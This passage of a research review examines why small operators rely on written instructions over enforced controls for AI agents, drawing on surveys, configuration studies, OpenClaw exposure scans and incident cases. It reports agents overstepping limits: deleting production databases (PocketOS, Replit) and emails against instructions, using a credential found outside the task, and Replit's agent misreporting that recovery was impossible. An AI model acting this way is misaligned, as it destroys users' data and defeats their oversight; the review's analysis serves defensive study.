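The same survey has evidence for both rival explanations, trust and missing controls. Of the respondents, 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, and 31.8% paid less attention after an agent had proved reliable. But 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources than they had. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so they wouldn't need constant watching. Many agents already offer some way to do this, so the respondent may not have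 known about it, may have found it too much work, or may have used a tool that lacked it.

### Security in micro and small firms

Official statistics cover the kind of organisation mostly missing from the agent study. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is based on interviews with a random sample of 2,112 British businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The survey separates micro businesses, with one to nine employees, from small ones, with 10 to 49. It excludes sole traders, and so most freelancers.

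Few of these firms have anyone whose job is security. In micro businesses, the person most responsible for it held an IT role in only 3% of cases, and was more often the chief executive (22%), another senior manager (18%) or the owner (16%). In small businesses, it was most often a general office manager (26%). However, 44% of micro and 64% of small businesses use an external security provider. If asked, such a provider could presumably set up a read-only account for an agent faster than the owner could.

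Small organisations do not appear to generally prefer written rules to enforced controls. Among micro businesses, 43% required two-factor authentication for at least some of their systems, but only 31% had a formal policy covering security. Among large businesses, the figures were 90% and 89%.

This fits the idea that small firms do whatever takes less work. The vendor builds two-factor authentication and may switch it on by default, while a formal policy takes hours to write. With an AI agent, written rules take less work than enforced controls. The comparison is loose, because a firm without a formal policy may still tell its staff what not to do, and some of the 43% may never have made a decision about their logins.

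The same survey supports the other explanations nearly as well. Security was a low priority in 30% of micro businesses and in none of the large ones. That may be reasonable, since among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, the median perceived cost of the worst one was £0, and only the top 5% of micro and small businesses put it at £4,000 or more. Most of these attacks were phishing attempts, so they are a poor guide to what an agent with write access could do to a database. But an owner who judges agents by past security problems could easily conclude that a written rule is enough.

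Ignorance is also common. Only 14% of micro businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic technical controls. But information alone often changes little. Among businesses that recalled some government guidance, 38% said they had changed something in response and 46% said they had done nothing.

DSIT and the Home Office directly asked businesses without cyber insurance why they didn't have it. Respondents could give more than one reason. 39% said they weren't aware of it, 34% that it wasn't a budgetary priority, 19% that it was too expensive, and 13% that they saw no need or no relevant risk. Insurance mainly takes money rather than set-up time, so the result doesn't apply directly to AI agents, but it shows that lack of awareness can be a more common answer than price.

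21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, and another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Of these businesses, 24% had security practices or processes for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans. The rate may be higher among businesses already using AI, since those only considering it had less reason to have anything in place. A "practice or process" could mean either a line in the staff handbook or a restricted account, and the practitioners' answers about limits are ambiguous in the same way.

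The 21% figure probably understates how many firms have AI on their computers. It is based on what the person responsible for security knew, and Klotz and colleagues point out that even chief information officers have a poor idea of what their staff use. The owner of a six-person shop is likely to know more about colleagues' habits, but could still miss an agent someone installed on a work laptop.

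### Separating effort from the other reasons

Difficulty getting access is clearly one reason people work around security. The borrowed logins are the best evidence, because they link a specific workaround to a specific delay. There is no evidence this clear for small operators of agents. The studies of employees and administrators mostly cover people in larger organisations, who face different obstacles, and the official survey has no question about whether an agent's limits are written or enforced.

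Counting mentions can't show which reason matters most. The multinational's employees mentioned slow access 38 times and poor fit 53 times, but people remember a control that blocks them every week better than one they waited for once. An operator who gave up on a control after ten minutes may not remember it, and one who never knew about it can't report it.

A better survey would start with the operator's own agent. The researcher would name a control that could enforce one of the operator's written rules, then ask whether the operator had heard of it, how long it would take to set up and how often the written rule was likely to fail. The clearest cases of provisioning friction would be operators who knew about the control and expected the rule to fail, but still put off setting the control up. The researcher would also need to inspect the agent's settings, because some operators may believe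 that a sentence in an instruction file already blocks the action.

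## Measurements of how agents are configured

Survey answers often don't distinguish a deny rule from a sentence in an instruction file, but reading the files and settings does. In 2026, researchers began reading them for thousands of public coding projects. Anthropic has also published usage data for Claude Code, and security companies have counted the OpenClaw agents they could reach over the internet.

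### Security rules in 481 instruction files

Yan asked how often Claude Code already has a control that fits a security rule someone has written. The study, from August 2026, had four steps:

1. Yan searched the code-hosting site GitHub for files named CLAUDE.md and kept 481, one per project, after dropping copies, very short files and files not mainly in English.
2. A script split the files into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not".
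3. A language model marked 870 of these as security-related, meaning that breaking them could, for example, expose data, interrupt a system or bypass a required approval. It judged that 144 of the 870 matched a built-in control, defined as one that an operator can configure without writing code.
4. Two security practitioners separately labelled 180 of the segments without seeing the model's answers, and Yan then settled their disagreements.

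By the model's count, 16.6% of the security rules had a matching control. In their final labels, the practitioners accepted only about 35% of the model's matches, leaving about 50 matches. Their labels also showed that the model had missed about a third of the real security rules, so the 4,661 segments probably contained nearly 1,160 rules. Dividing the matches by the rules gives Yan's main estimate of about 4.4% (95% confidence interval, 2.6% to 6.7%).

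Few of the written rules have an equivalent among Claude Code's permission rules. "Do not run rails credentials" is one that does, because a deny rule can block that exact command, which opens a web application's stored secrets. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent because permission rules can match a command or a file path but can't check the contents of a commit for a password.

Rules with conditions explain part of the gap between 4.4% and 16%. One project allows `npm publish` only when it is making a release. A deny rule would block releases too, and an approval prompt would appear even when no release was due, so the strict standard counts this as no match. That seems a little harsh, because a prompt before every publication would still give someone a chance to stop a wrong one. The 4.4% figure is the better measure of how often a control can replace a written rule, while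 the 16% figure is closer to how often a control would help at all.

Yan contrasts the instruction file, a "write-only channel", with ordinary programming, where code that breaks a requirement fails to compile or fails a test. The wording of a rule doesn't indicate whether a control could enforce it. The model matched 23% of the rules with "never" to a control, 19% of those with "do not" and 7% of those with "must", but the margins of error overlap.

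The study's word search missed some security rules, such as those phrased as flat statements. When a practitioner read 50 of the files in full, they found 95 rules, of which the search had caught 63 (66.3%). The files also aren't a random sample, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, ranked by relevance. Finally, Yan checked only whether a control exists for each rule. Some teams may enforce an unmatched rule with their own scripts, and others may never have switched on the control for a matched one.

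The sample is probably closer to small operators than the samples in most research on agents, since 58% of the projects had no stars (GitHub's version of likes). But large companies can also publish projects that get no stars.

### Rules that would need extra code

Many of the unmatched rules will stay unenforced however simple Claude Code's settings page becomes, because it has no setting for them.

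However, a missing built-in control doesn't always mean that enforcement is impossible. The model sorted the 726 unmatched rules by what they would need:

- For 446, a fixed check would work, but someone would have to write or install extra code.
- For 181, something would have to make an open-ended judgement in each case.
- For 99, the check would depend on information that Claude Code can't see, such as whether a colleague had approved the action.

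No person checked these labels, and Yan warns against using them to estimate how much of the gap extra code could close. If they are roughly right, about half of the 870 rules could be enforced by controls, but not by ready-made ones. For example, a secret scanner could enforce "Never commit secrets" by inspecting every commit. For such rules, lacking a control means having to build or install one that the vendor hasn't supplied. About a third of the rules would be impossible to enforce with a fixed check, though a model-based check might help.

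Yan also left out controls in other systems. The online shop's rule against changing the customer database would probably count as unmatched, because a script can bypass Claude Code's permission rules, but a read-only database account would enforce it. An operator who knows how to restrict databases and cloud accounts can therefore enforce more of their rules than the 4.4% that the agent's own settings can enforce.

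### Instruction files in popular projects

Most instruction files contain little about security. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 GitHub projects in October 2026, all with at least 1,000 stars, recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. Nearly all the projects with such a file had written at least one rule, and 77.8% had prohibited something, but the most common subjects were code style, building the software and how the agent should work.

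A language model found security content in 41.8% of the files. Zarzycki tested the model on 324 files that people had already labelled, found that it applied labels too freely, and corrected the figure with a standard formula:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q is the share of files the model labelled, Se is the share of real security files it labels, and Sp is the share of other files it correctly leaves unlabelled. The corrected estimate p is 28%, with an interval of 22–33%. In a separate check of 60 statements, Zarzycki agreed with the models about the subject area only 43–50% of the time, so topic counts like this one are rough.

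An earlier and much smaller study, *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025), suggests a similar pattern. It sorted the section headings of 328 CLAUDE.md files by subject. Software architecture was the most common subject, appearing in 72.6% of files, followed by development guidelines. Security was not among the leading subjects.

If about seven in ten files have no security content, many projects have no written security rule and perhaps no enforced one either. The idea that operators choose written rules over controls to save effort doesn't explain this well, because writing a rule takes only a minute. The developers may see little at stake, may trust the agent, or may not have thought about security.

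Instruction files were more common in the most popular projects. Of the 89 projects with more than 100,000 stars, 59.6% had one, compared with 23.2% of projects with 1,000 to 5,000 stars. Stars measure popularity rather than staff, and the census left out projects with fewer than 1,000 stars, which probably include most freelancers' projects. Still, the pattern suggests that people who have the resources for enforced controls write instructions too.

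Some operators have Claude Code draft the file with its `/init` command. Zarzycki found the command's standard opening line in 11.5% of the projects with instructions.

### Settings that projects share

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) studied the settings and tools that projects distribute with their instruction files. The researchers, who work at the software company Red Hat, used September 2026 scans of 3,171 GitHub projects. Of these, 2,660 combined at least two kinds of agent configuration, and the other 511 were collections of skills (reusable instructions).

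They found at least one security exposure in 15.4% of the setups:

- **Tools without a fixed version (9.8%).** The setup tells the agent to download a tool but doesn't name a version, so a later release can change what the agent runs without anyone editing the setup. Among setups that connected tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this, the share was 24.5%.
- **Skills that approve too much in advance (3.8%).** The skill lets the agent use a broad class of commands without asking while it is active.
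- **Broad permission to run commands (2.5%).** The settings let the agent run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, without asking.

These figures describe what the files permit. A project may run its agent in a sandbox where a broad permission does little harm. Kapner and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the exposures.

Only 533 of the 2,660 setups (20%) included hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work, or settings files, where a shared deny rule would normally be. Before choosing the sample, the researchers had also set aside 1,633 projects that contained only instruction files, about a quarter of the 6,230 candidates in which they found any agent configuration.

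Some of those 1,633 projects may have enforced controls, even though they look like the clearest examples of operators relying on written rules alone. Developers can keep permission settings on their own computers, where a scan of public projects can't find them. Kapner and colleagues also did not count deny rules, because they searched for settings that loosen control.

A mistake in the study shows how hard permission rules are to read. The researchers' program at first counted any rule that allowed all `find` commands as dangerous, because `find` can also start other programs. A second program, which they wrote to check the first, had the same error. They removed 62 findings because, according to Claude Code's documentation, such a rule doesn't approve those uses of `find`. A freelancer without their training would probably have even more trouble working out what a rule allows.

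### What Claude Code users allow

Settings on people's own computers seem to be much looser. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had manually created a rule that let Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking. Most of these rules seem to have been very broad. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`.

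An agent that may freely run an interpreter such as Python can write a script that deletes files or contacts a website, so Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who created a rule created a very broad one. If they are shares of those who had created a rule, about a quarter of all users had a very broad one.

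Both figures are far higher than those from Kapner and colleagues, who found broad permission to run commands in 2.5% of shared setups and in 12.6% of setups with hooks or settings files. The two groups of people differ, but a simpler reason may be that colleagues and strangers can read a shared settings file, while a personal one accumulates exceptions that nobody reviews.

Many users also turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of the bypass sessions are probably safe, because deny rules still apply and some users may run the agent on a disposable machine.

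The 97% approval rate for prompts could be reasonable if nearly all requests are harmless, and Anthropic says most of them probably are. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so these rejections are weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command. Anthropic examined that question more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

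Users who wrote a rule by hand knew that permission settings existed and could change them. A deny rule goes in the same kind of settings file and has much the same form, so neither ignorance of the settings nor difficulty editing them is a good explanation when these users have no deny rule. They used their effort to stop interruptions, which fits trust in the model as well as it fits the provisioning friction that comes while the agent works.

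Anthropic gave no figures for deny rules or for its sandbox, so nobody outside the company can tell how many users have both broad permissions and firm limits. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* tells users to turn the sandbox on, set its boundary and "fix what it breaks". The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the agent's built-in file tools and MCP tools run outside it.

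Anthropic published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look ineffective. The figures may still be accurate, but no one else has the logs needed to check them.

The figures also don't separate small operators from large ones. A freelancer and a bank's engineer both count as command-line users. Anthropic could at least compare its individual, Team and Enterprise plans as a rough guide to size. One customer story suggests that the habit of bypassing checks isn't limited to small operators. Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards it.

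The data describe Claude Code before the new default. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules while it is on, so a forgotten `Bash(python:*)` rule now matters less for users who accepted the new default.

### OpenClaw agents that anyone could reach

Many OpenClaw users nearly fit the definition of a small operator. They install the agent themselves, often on a spare laptop or a cheap rented server. In early 2026, several security companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control panel, the web page owners use to direct the agent.

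Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security-ratings company Bitsight, gave the first counts of exposed OpenClaw instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported a larger count from SecurityScorecard, another ratings company. An article on longform.social gives two later figures.

| Count by | Exposed agents | Date in 2026 | Reported by |
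|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 21,639 | 31 January | Censys |
| Bitsight | over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Cruz |
| SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | early February | Infosecurity Magazine |
| SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | later in February | longform.social |
| Censys | 63,070 | 31 March | longform.social |

The counts differ partly because OpenClaw was spreading quickly. Censys saw it grow from about 1,000 exposed agents to over 21,000 in less than a week. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says that the company's scanners found more than 40,000 in their first 24 hours and that the number kept rising. The company updated its public dashboard every 15 minutes, so the total a journalist saw depended on when they checked.

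The companies also counted different things. Censys searched for web pages with either of the agent's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot, in the title. The project was renamed OpenClaw the day before the count, so the search may have missed the newest copies. Cruz counted every distinct agent that appeared in 13 days of scans, even those online for only a day, but looked only at OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel for network connections). SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 agents at 28,663 internet addresses. Counting addresses instead would have put its total slightly below Bitsight's.

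An agent counted as "exposed" isn't necessarily open to outsiders. Censys found that most of the exposed control panels still required a token, a kind of password. Modat, another internet-scanning company, found 1,487 machines that revealed the agent's presence on the network, but only 88 of them had a control panel that outsiders could reach.

It is unclear whether exposure was falling by the end of March. Longform.social concludes that it fell by about 53% in six weeks, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with Censys' 63,070, and the two companies use different methods. Censys' own counts nearly tripled between January and March. Censys may have changed its method too, but its two counts are probably easier to compare with each other than with SecurityScorecard's.

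### How owners got past OpenClaw's safeguards

An exposed control panel is a different problem from a missing deny rule because it affects who can command the agent, not what the agent may do. But it shows how owners respond when a control gets in the way of something they want.

In Cruz's reconstruction of the usual sequence, the owner first chooses during set-up whether OpenClaw accepts connections from the same computer only, from a private network run through the service Tailscale, or from every network the computer is on. An owner who wants to reach the agent from a phone without setting up a private network picks the last option. The control panel then rejects unencrypted connections from outside, and the error message includes the name of a setting that relaxes the check. With that setting on, OpenClaw still requires a password or token, but it accepts one as short as "a".

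Some owners instead put a reverse proxy, a second program that passes on outside requests, in front of OpenClaw. These requests then appear to come from the computer OpenClaw runs on, so anyone may be able to use the agent without a password.

This is some of the best evidence that people weaken an agent's controls to save effort. The safer route took more work than the unsafe one, which needed only a single setting, and the two workarounds were the most common that Cruz observed. But Cruz inferred the owners' reasons from their configurations without interviewing them. Some owners may not have understood that the setting exposed them, even though OpenClaw displays a warning during installation.

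It is also unclear how many owners overrode a safe default. Censys says that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, but SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that it listens on every network by default. The default may depend on the version or installation method, as it did with MongoDB.

Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe three successive barriers. Users may not recognise the risk. If they do, they may not find clear instructions, and if they find instructions, they may lack the skill to follow them. Only the second and third barriers are provisioning friction. Zheng and colleagues argue that these barriers exist but don't measure them, so it is hard to say how many owners stop at each.

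### OpenClaw's changing defaults

OpenClaw's developers closed several of these gaps during 2026. In January, OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) locked down incoming direct messages by default, so strangers could no longer simply message the agent. At the end of that month, the first version under the OpenClaw name removed the option to run without any login. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a March test version blocks the installation of a plug-in if a scan finds dangerous code, unless the owner explicitly overrides the block. A May test version began requiring owners to pair a device with the control panel before using it through a proxy, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), which should make the reverse-proxy shortcut harder to use.

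However, Cruz found that the number of Moltbot installations kept growing after the project became OpenClaw, and those older versions could still run without a login.

The developers have been slower to limit what the agent itself can do. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code in August but left it off by default, so owners have to find it and switch it on. The same release simplified installation by postponing the more complex configuration, so that people could start talking to their agent sooner.

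ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a user's October test of OpenClaw 2026.9.3 on a home computer. OpenClaw's security audit gave a critical warning that the sandbox was off while the agent had web access. The agent could read, change and delete files outside the folder the user had assigned to it. This was one person's test with a small model, but the sandbox is also off by default in version 2.0.

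The latest published count of exposed agents seems to be from March, five months before version 2.0. A new internet scan couldn't show how many owners had switched on the sandbox, because it can detect whether a control panel responds but not which files the agent behind it can open. To measure that, researchers would need settings from the owners' machines, like those Anthropic has for Claude Code.

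## Case reports of agents that broke written rules

Incident reports, usually in the words of the person who lost the data, describe what agents did, while configuration files and scans show what agents could do. Three cases are documented well enough to compare the written rule with the control that would have stopped the agent, and to ask why that control was missing.

### How PocketOS lost its database

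PocketOS, which its founder Jer Crane calls a small business, makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this order of events:

1. The agent (the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system.
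2. It met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a storage unit that holds a database's files.
3. It needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent one delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and its backups disappeared with it. This took nine seconds.

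The agent had written safety rules from both PocketOS and Cursor. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent cited a rule against guessing and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands", and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote the explanation after the event, and it may not describe the real cause.

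The second rule also had a gap. It covered only commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A colleague would have understood that the rule's purpose covered the volume. A deny rule with the same narrow scope would not have stopped the deletion either.

### Whether a domains-only token was possible

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. Crane writes that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway's set-up page had no warning about this.

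PocketOS could not have made a token for domains alone. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* lists three types of token: a personal token for everything in the account, a team token for everything a team owns, and a project token. The current version, *Public API*, lists the same types, with "workspace" in place of "team", and states that a project token works in only one environment, such as staging or production. All three limit where a token works, but none limits it to one kind of action. Outside apps can use a separate login system, but Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists its permissions by role and project, with none for domains.

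Railway had confirmed this gap a few months before the incident. In *Generating tokens for PR deployments*, a customer, thazhemadam, wanted a token that could check the status of temporary test environments. An employee recommended an account-level token and added, "We do not offer more granular permissioning."

Both sides overstated their case. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment, but project tokens are. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that "the right scope existed". A narrower scope did exist, but it might not have prevented the deletion. If PocketOS needed the token for its live site's domains, a project token would have had to work in production, where the volume was. Railway might still have blocked the deletion, because it rejects some requests made with a project token even within that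 token's environment, but its documents don't show whether this request would have been one of them.

Abdelwahab also made an admission that bears directly on provisioning friction. The token had the broadest access Railway offers, and Abdelwahab explained that "the path of least resistance" through the set-up page had led to a token more powerful than the job needed. Support threads show how this could happen:

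- About two years before the incident, pascal, in *API key with restricted scope?*, tried to use a project token and kept getting "Not Authorized" errors. Staff suggested an account token instead. The customer eventually found that project tokens needed a different header, which the documentation didn't mention, and wrote the correction for Railway.
- In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer points out that leaving the workspace field blank creates the broadest token, and calls this slightly unintuitive.
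- Some months after the incident, Weber asked why new tokens failed a test query. They were workspace tokens, and the query works only with account tokens. The reply recommended an account token with access to every workspace, although Weber wanted to manage a single project. A different test query might have been enough.

In these threads, customers who wanted a narrow token had to do extra work, and staff sometimes steered them away from it. The threads come from people who had trouble, so they can't show how many customers choose a broad token. Railway now publishes guidance, itself a written rule, that advises AI agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job.

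### The dispute over blame and the 48-hour delay

Crane blamed both Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway, which let one command destroy a production database while promoting a connector for AI agents. Crane argued that system prompts are only advisory, so enforcement has to be in the services an agent uses.

Critics blamed the operator. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) asked why anyone would let an agent delete volumes at all. A Railway customer, sungkhum, raised the incident on the company's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another member replied that people would be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file".

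The critics have a point about the file, since PocketOS could have moved the token out of the agent's reach in minutes. A sandbox that blocked Railway's address would also have stopped the command, and a separate copy of the data with another company would have limited the damage. However, Crane didn't knowingly give the agent permission to delete anything, and says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. This suggests that PocketOS lacked these protections more because it didn't know the danger, partly because of a confusing set-up page, than because it had decided they were too much work.

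At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the delete command had made the customer's ordinary backups appear unavailable.

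Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, so that owners could change their minds, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same delay for the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

This change protects customers automatically, even if they have never heard of it. An agent can still delete a volume, but the owner can undo the deletion if they notice within two days. The change probably wouldn't help if an agent logged in to the database and emptied the tables, because the volume itself would not have been deleted. There is still no token type that allows changes to domains without also allowing deletion.

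### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs for people who may not know how to code. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025) and not to change any code without permission (AI Incident Database, *Report 5578*, 2025).

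On the ninth day of the project, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back.

Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure, which makes it sound like a setting Lemkin had turned on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one more instruction in the conversation, which the agent could weigh against the others.

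A separate production database that the agent had no password for would have stopped the deletion, but Replit didn't offer one as standard. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that development and production originally shared a single database, which made changes simpler. In the forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a new user asked how to protect live data during updates and learned that Replit didn't directly allow separate databases.

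Determined users could connect a second database from another company. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a user who tried this reports that the agent deleted a database during the set-up. The user recovered it, but found the other safeguards confusing too and put them off while considering whether to hire help. This is a rare first-hand account of a small operator who knew about a control and wanted it, but gave up partly because of the work and partly because of a frightening accident. It covers only one person's experience.

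Replit introduced separate databases for development and production within days of Lemkin's loss, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. By July 2026, Replit's documentation described an agent that edits the development database while each published app gets its own production database, so customers no longer have to build the separation themselves.

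Some risk remains when the owner publishes, because Replit then applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent deleted a table in development, publishing could delete the live one too. The owner has a chance to stop this, but someone who doesn't understand databases may not recognise the danger.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent working on her email. She had told it to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting messages anyway. Wang and colleagues report that she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, with no effect. She had to go to her computer to end the program, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

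*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent had summarised its conversation history and lost the instruction to wait. This matches the compaction failures that Salle and colleagues measured, though it is the user's own diagnosis. If it is right, the rule was no longer in the text the agent was working from, so the agent didn't disregard it.

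Read-only access to the mailbox, which Gmail offers to connected programs, would have prevented the deletions. With that access, the agent could still have listed messages for Yue to delete herself, though she would have lost some of the convenience she wanted. An approval step in OpenClaw's software, outside the conversation, would have let the agent delete messages once she agreed. It would also have survived compaction, because the software, not the model, would have tracked her approvals.

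A safety specialist presumably knew that models can break instructions, so it's unlikely that they relied on a written instruction because they were unaware of the general risk. It seems more plausible that they trusted this particular agent or wanted it to finish the whole job, but the accounts don't establish either.

OpenClaw's later changes to its default settings mostly concerned who could send commands to the agent. The optional sandbox in version 2.0 was designed for untrusted code. Neither would have stopped an agent from deleting mail in an account its owner had connected.

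### Counts from larger collections

Two collections from late 2026 cover similar failures on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure, with some incidents in more than one type. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 descriptions of agents that hadn't behaved as their users expected.

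| Failure | Count | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 of 695 | Wang and colleagues |
| User couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 of 695 | Wang and colleagues |
| User had no real chance to stop a visible failure | 60 of 695 | Wang and colleagues |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 of 6,623 | Mittal and colleagues |
| Acted outside the task | 498 of 6,623 | Mittal and colleagues |
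| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 of 6,623 | Mittal and colleagues |
| Bypassed or disabled a security control | 88 of 6,623 | Mittal and colleagues |

The first row covers a wide range of incidents, including one that no scoped credential would have prevented, in which an image generator lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. In 91 of the 261 incidents, the system was working with considerable autonomy, and these are closer to the PocketOS and Replit cases.

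Agents acted without asking in 276 cases, and users complained that the agent asked too often in 81. This doesn't show that agents ask too seldom overall, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. The true numbers in the collection are also higher, because the language model found only about two-thirds of the failures present in a test against human labels, though it was correct on 95% of those it reported.

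In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed a much smaller set of 30 episodes from public complaints about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and examined what people had believed about their protection. In five episodes, the person had relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. One user told Gemini CLI to show a list of old notes before deleting any, and it deleted thousands of current ones. The user's message had no punctuation and could be misread.

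Enforced controls also failed in three episodes where the person understood them correctly. In one, a Gemini CLI user had 14 deny rules against dangerous commands, and the program listed all of them as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. Someone else reproduced the fault.

In the largest group, 17 episodes, the controls worked as designed but didn't cover what the operator thought they covered. These operators had already put some effort into controls, so making setup quicker wouldn't have been enough. They also needed to see what each control covered. Yan coded every episode alone and chose cases with good documentation, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

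### What incident reports leave out

The PocketOS incident report shows that an agent with written safety rules can still look for another credential and use it to delete production data.

Incident reports can't show how often agents break written rules, because when a rule works, the agent finishes its task and nobody writes about it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 487 records, points out that successful controls go unreported too. In 390 of those records, the sources didn't establish whether any control had worked or failed.

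The number of publicly reported failures also depends on how many operators use each kind of protection. Suppose 100,000 operators rely on written rules and 10,000 on enforced controls. If each method fails for one operator in 1,000 a year and a tenth of the victims go public, the public will hear of ten failures of written rules and one failure of a control each year, even though the two are equally reliable. Comparing their reliability requires controlled tests, in which researchers know how many times each rule held.

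The record also overrepresents cases that attract attention. Lemkin had an audience, Yue worked on safety at Meta, and Crane's post spread widely. A freelancer who loses a client's test database may tell only the client. Reports can also preserve early errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss" although Railway recovered the data.

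To test how well public complaints reflect experience, Mittal and colleagues showed 73 regular users of agents short descriptions of the 23 types of failure in their collection and asked which ones they had experienced. The ranking by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Only 14 to 17 users rated each type, so the ranking by experience is imprecise, but the result is a good reason not to treat the Reddit counts as failure rates.

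The 73 users also described what they would change after a failure. If misplaced trust explains missing controls, people should add controls after a failure, and Yan found some support for this. In the complaints that recorded what people did next, users tended to move towards mechanisms they could inspect, such as a script that checks each change before the agent makes it.

Users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues most often proposed rewriting the agent's instructions as a long-term fix, which made up 36% of the remedies they described. People who had experienced a failure were less likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions than people who had only imagined one. This may be because the most common failures people had experienced included flattery and overconfidence, which no permission setting can fix. The work of setting up permissions may also have put them off. Users did tend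 to propose changing permissions when the failure was an agent exceeding its authority. The survey covered what users planned to do, so it is unclear how many had actually changed a setting.

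## Controlled tests of written rules against enforced controls

Most controlled tests use simulated customers, databases and services, so researchers can count every chance an agent has to break a rule, and failures harm nobody.

### An airline's rule as a sentence and as a check

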